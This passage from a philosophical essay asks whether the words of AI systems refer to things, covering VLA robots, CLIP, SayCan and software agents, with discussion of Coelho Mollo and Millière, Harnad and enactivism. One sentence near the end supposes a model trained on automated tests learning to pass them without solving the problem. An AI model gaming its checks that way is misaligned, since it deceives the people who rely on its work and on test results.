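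Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the newer model follows new commands and can use unfamiliar kitchen appliances. The model also got a new robot to fold laundry, although the company had no laundry data for that robot. The company calls these results the "first signs" of recombining skills to solve new problems. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) warns that reported success rates may overestimate how flexible the robots are, because most tests of these models use a small, hand-picked set of commands. It adds that current models can't reliably detect ambiguous or contradictory commands.

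So words do guide a robot's actions on unfamiliar objects, but unreliably. These errors don't show that the words fail to refer, because picking up a bowl when asked for a cup is a mistake only if "cup" applies to some objects and not others. This leaves open what determines which objects the word applies to.

### Why a body might add nothing

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that extra senses and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Senses and a body are not necessary if fine-tuning can give a text-only model states that refer. To show that they are not sufficient either, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine, in a preprint of their paper, a device called a sensorigraph that records everything a person senses and every movement the person makes over a lifetime. A model then learns to predict each moment of these recordings from the moments before it.

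Such a model would connect the word "football" to the sight of a pitch and the feel of a kick, and its sensorimotor grounding would be as good as possible. But it would learn from recordings of other people's contact with footballs, and its only task would be to predict what comes next. It would resemble a language model in both respects, so if prediction doesn't make a language model's words refer, richer recordings won't help.

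Their verdicts on actual systems depend on what each was trained to achieve:

| System | What counts as success in training | Verdict on reference |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Matching pictures with their own captions | No obvious source of it |
| SayCan, a robot with a language model as planner | Nothing the robot does affects the language model | The body adds nothing |
| An agent in a virtual room (Hill and colleagues, 2020) | Picking up the object named | Its words refer to virtual objects |
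| RT-2 and OpenVLA | Turning images and instructions into actions that achieve goals | Inherited from the language model, and plausibly strengthened |

SayCan's language model turns "bring me an apple" into steps such as "find an apple" and "pick up the apple", which other software carries out. The language model does not change if the robot returns with a lemon. Hill's agent, by contrast, looks at an unfamiliar object, receives the text "This is a dax", and later gets a reward if it picks up a dax on request.

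Coelho Mollo and Millière's verdict on SayCan is convincing, but their verdict on CLIP is harder to reconcile with what they say about chatbots. They object that CLIP learns which captions go with which pictures, not which captions are true. But most captions are roughly true, and a state that tracks horses helps CLIP match them to pictures. If all the caption writers called mules horses, training would reward CLIP for making the same mistake, but training on people's preferences would also reward a mistake that all the judges shared. The judges, unlike the caption writers, are explicitly told to prefer true answers, but that seems a weak reason to say that a chatbot's states refer and CLIP's do not.

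In their 2026 reflections, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the most interesting cases are now models whose training "actually couples perception, action, and success", such as Google's Gemini Robotics and the π series. They argue that training keeps some of these models' internal states because those states lead to actions that have the intended effect on the world.

This fits reinforcement learning better than imitation. A model that learns by copying succeeds when its movement matches the recording, just as a language model succeeds when it predicts the next token, although the recordings mostly show actions that worked. When the reward depends on whether the actual cup ends up on the plate, a gripper that closes on air fails even if everyone expected it to succeed. Such a reward partly separates facts from human beliefs, which training on judges' preferences could not do, but someone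 still has to decide that cups belong on plates and check the result.

The meaning of "cup" also remains partly unsettled. As with the frog and the fly, a state that guides the gripper to cups might represent cups, or just things with a rim of a certain size. Success in a kitchen also gives the robot no new connection to zebras. Harnad could answer that it doesn't need one, since a robot that had learned a few hundred words by handling things could learn "zebra" from a description.

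### Does anything matter to a robot?

Writers who hold that the body is essential to meaning disagree about what it contributes. Followers of Barsalou's approach think that people understand words by partly re-enacting perception, action and feeling. *Situated and Embodied Language Acquisition*, a consensus paper by researchers in this field, concludes that these mechanisms operate in children as well as adults. But it reports that studies have either not found the effects in younger children or not looked for them, and it suggests that embodied meanings build up over many situations.

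Trott writes in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)* that if re-enactment is a necessary part of human comprehension, it seems fair to deny in advance that language models understand as people do. This reasoning applies to models that learn from text alone. A robot that reused its own states of seeing and grasping a cup whenever it processed the word "cup" might meet the requirement, at least for words like that one.

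No camera or arm could meet the enactive requirement. Enactive philosophers start from the fact that a living thing must keep producing and repairing itself or die. In an example from the biologist Francisco Varela, a bacterium swims towards sugar. Sugar molecules exist whether or not bacteria do, but sugar is food only for something whose metabolism needs it. The philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo adds that an organism must regulate itself by responding to a worsening condition before it becomes fatal.

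By this standard, a robot that drops a cup has lost nothing. Giving it a battery to keep charged would hardly change this, because the robot needs power to operate but not to continue existing. It can stand in a cupboard for a year with a flat battery and resume work as soon as someone plugs it in, whereas an animal that has starved to death can't be revived.

The objection identifies a real difference between robots and animals. It shows that nothing is good or bad for the robot, but the robot's states could still be about something. On a selection-based theory, a state can have the function of tracking cups, and can fail to track them, even if the result doesn't matter to the system. People also refer easily to comets and prime numbers, which make no difference to their survival.

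An enactive philosopher can reply that human concern for distant things grows out of more basic concerns, and that a system with nothing at stake has functions only in a theorist's description. The first claim is plausible as an account of human development. The second is harder to accept, because the system did undergo selection, whether or not a theorist describes it. In any case, being alive isn't enough to make words refer, since bacteria have as much at stake as any other living thing but have no words. The enactive case is therefore stronger against the claim that robots understand or care about what they say than against the claim that their words refer.

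### Agents that act through software

A software agent is a language model in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it, and the result goes back into the model's input as text. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete an old draft. The agent tries to delete "draft2.txt", gets a "file not found" error, lists the folder's contents, and finds the draft under another name.

The error message is only text, but unlike the text of a book, it results from the state of the disk a moment earlier and would have been different if the file had been there. In Peirce's terms, the message is an index of what is on the disk, as a weathercock is of the wind. The agent can also act on the file and check the result, so it has a version of the interaction that Harnad says text-only models lack.

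This contact extends only to things that software can reach. An agent that opens a web page about zebras is in contact with the page, but its connection to zebras still depends on a writer, as it did in training. Some things outside the computer are more accessible because they consist largely of records. For example, a seat reservation is mostly an entry in a railway's database, so an agent that cancels the entry has acted on the reservation itself.

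Searle could repeat his argument here: in the room, he could hand out characters that delete files and receive characters that report the results without knowing that any files exist. Harnad's defence of robots doesn't obviously help the agent, since it depends on the fact that a person who calculates a camera's output hasn't turned light into a signal, whereas a file system is already computation. But a programmer who says "I deleted the wrong file" is plainly talking about something, and anyone who dismisses files because they are computation also has to dismiss the virtual objects that Hill's agent learns to name.

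Training again matters most in Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory. An ordinary chatbot connected to a file system is in the same position as SayCan's planner, because failures during use don't change its parameters. It can adjust to an error message within a session, which Coelho Mollo and Millière count as a temporary kind of learning. Developers now also train agents by reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. The reward then depends on what the program does, not on whether a judge believes it works. The case that a model's word "file" refers may therefore be stronger than the case for its word "zebra". But the tests can be a poor substitute for the goal, and if a model learns to pass them without solving the problem, its states track the tests rather than the problem.

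It is also unclear which part of such a system would carry the meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention the base model, the temporary state of the whole system, a planning module, and the loop of tool use over time as candidates. They suggest that different parts may acquire content in different ways, through their own histories and functions.

The draft example supports this suggestion. Suppose the agent keeps a note that reads "old draft = essay_final.txt". Whatever general grasp the model has of drafts and files comes from its training, but nothing in its parameters concerns this particular file. The note picks out the file but means nothing until the model reads it, like a word on one of Harnad's printed pages. If the user switches to another model halfway through the task, the new model can read the note and delete the same file. Reference to that file must therefore depend on both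 the note and whichever model reads it, while each model has the general meaning of "file" on its own.

The agent's mistakes divide in the same way. If the note contains the wrong name, the model will delete the wrong file even if it reads the note perfectly. The model can also confuse two similar names when the note is right, in which case the note has no error to correct.
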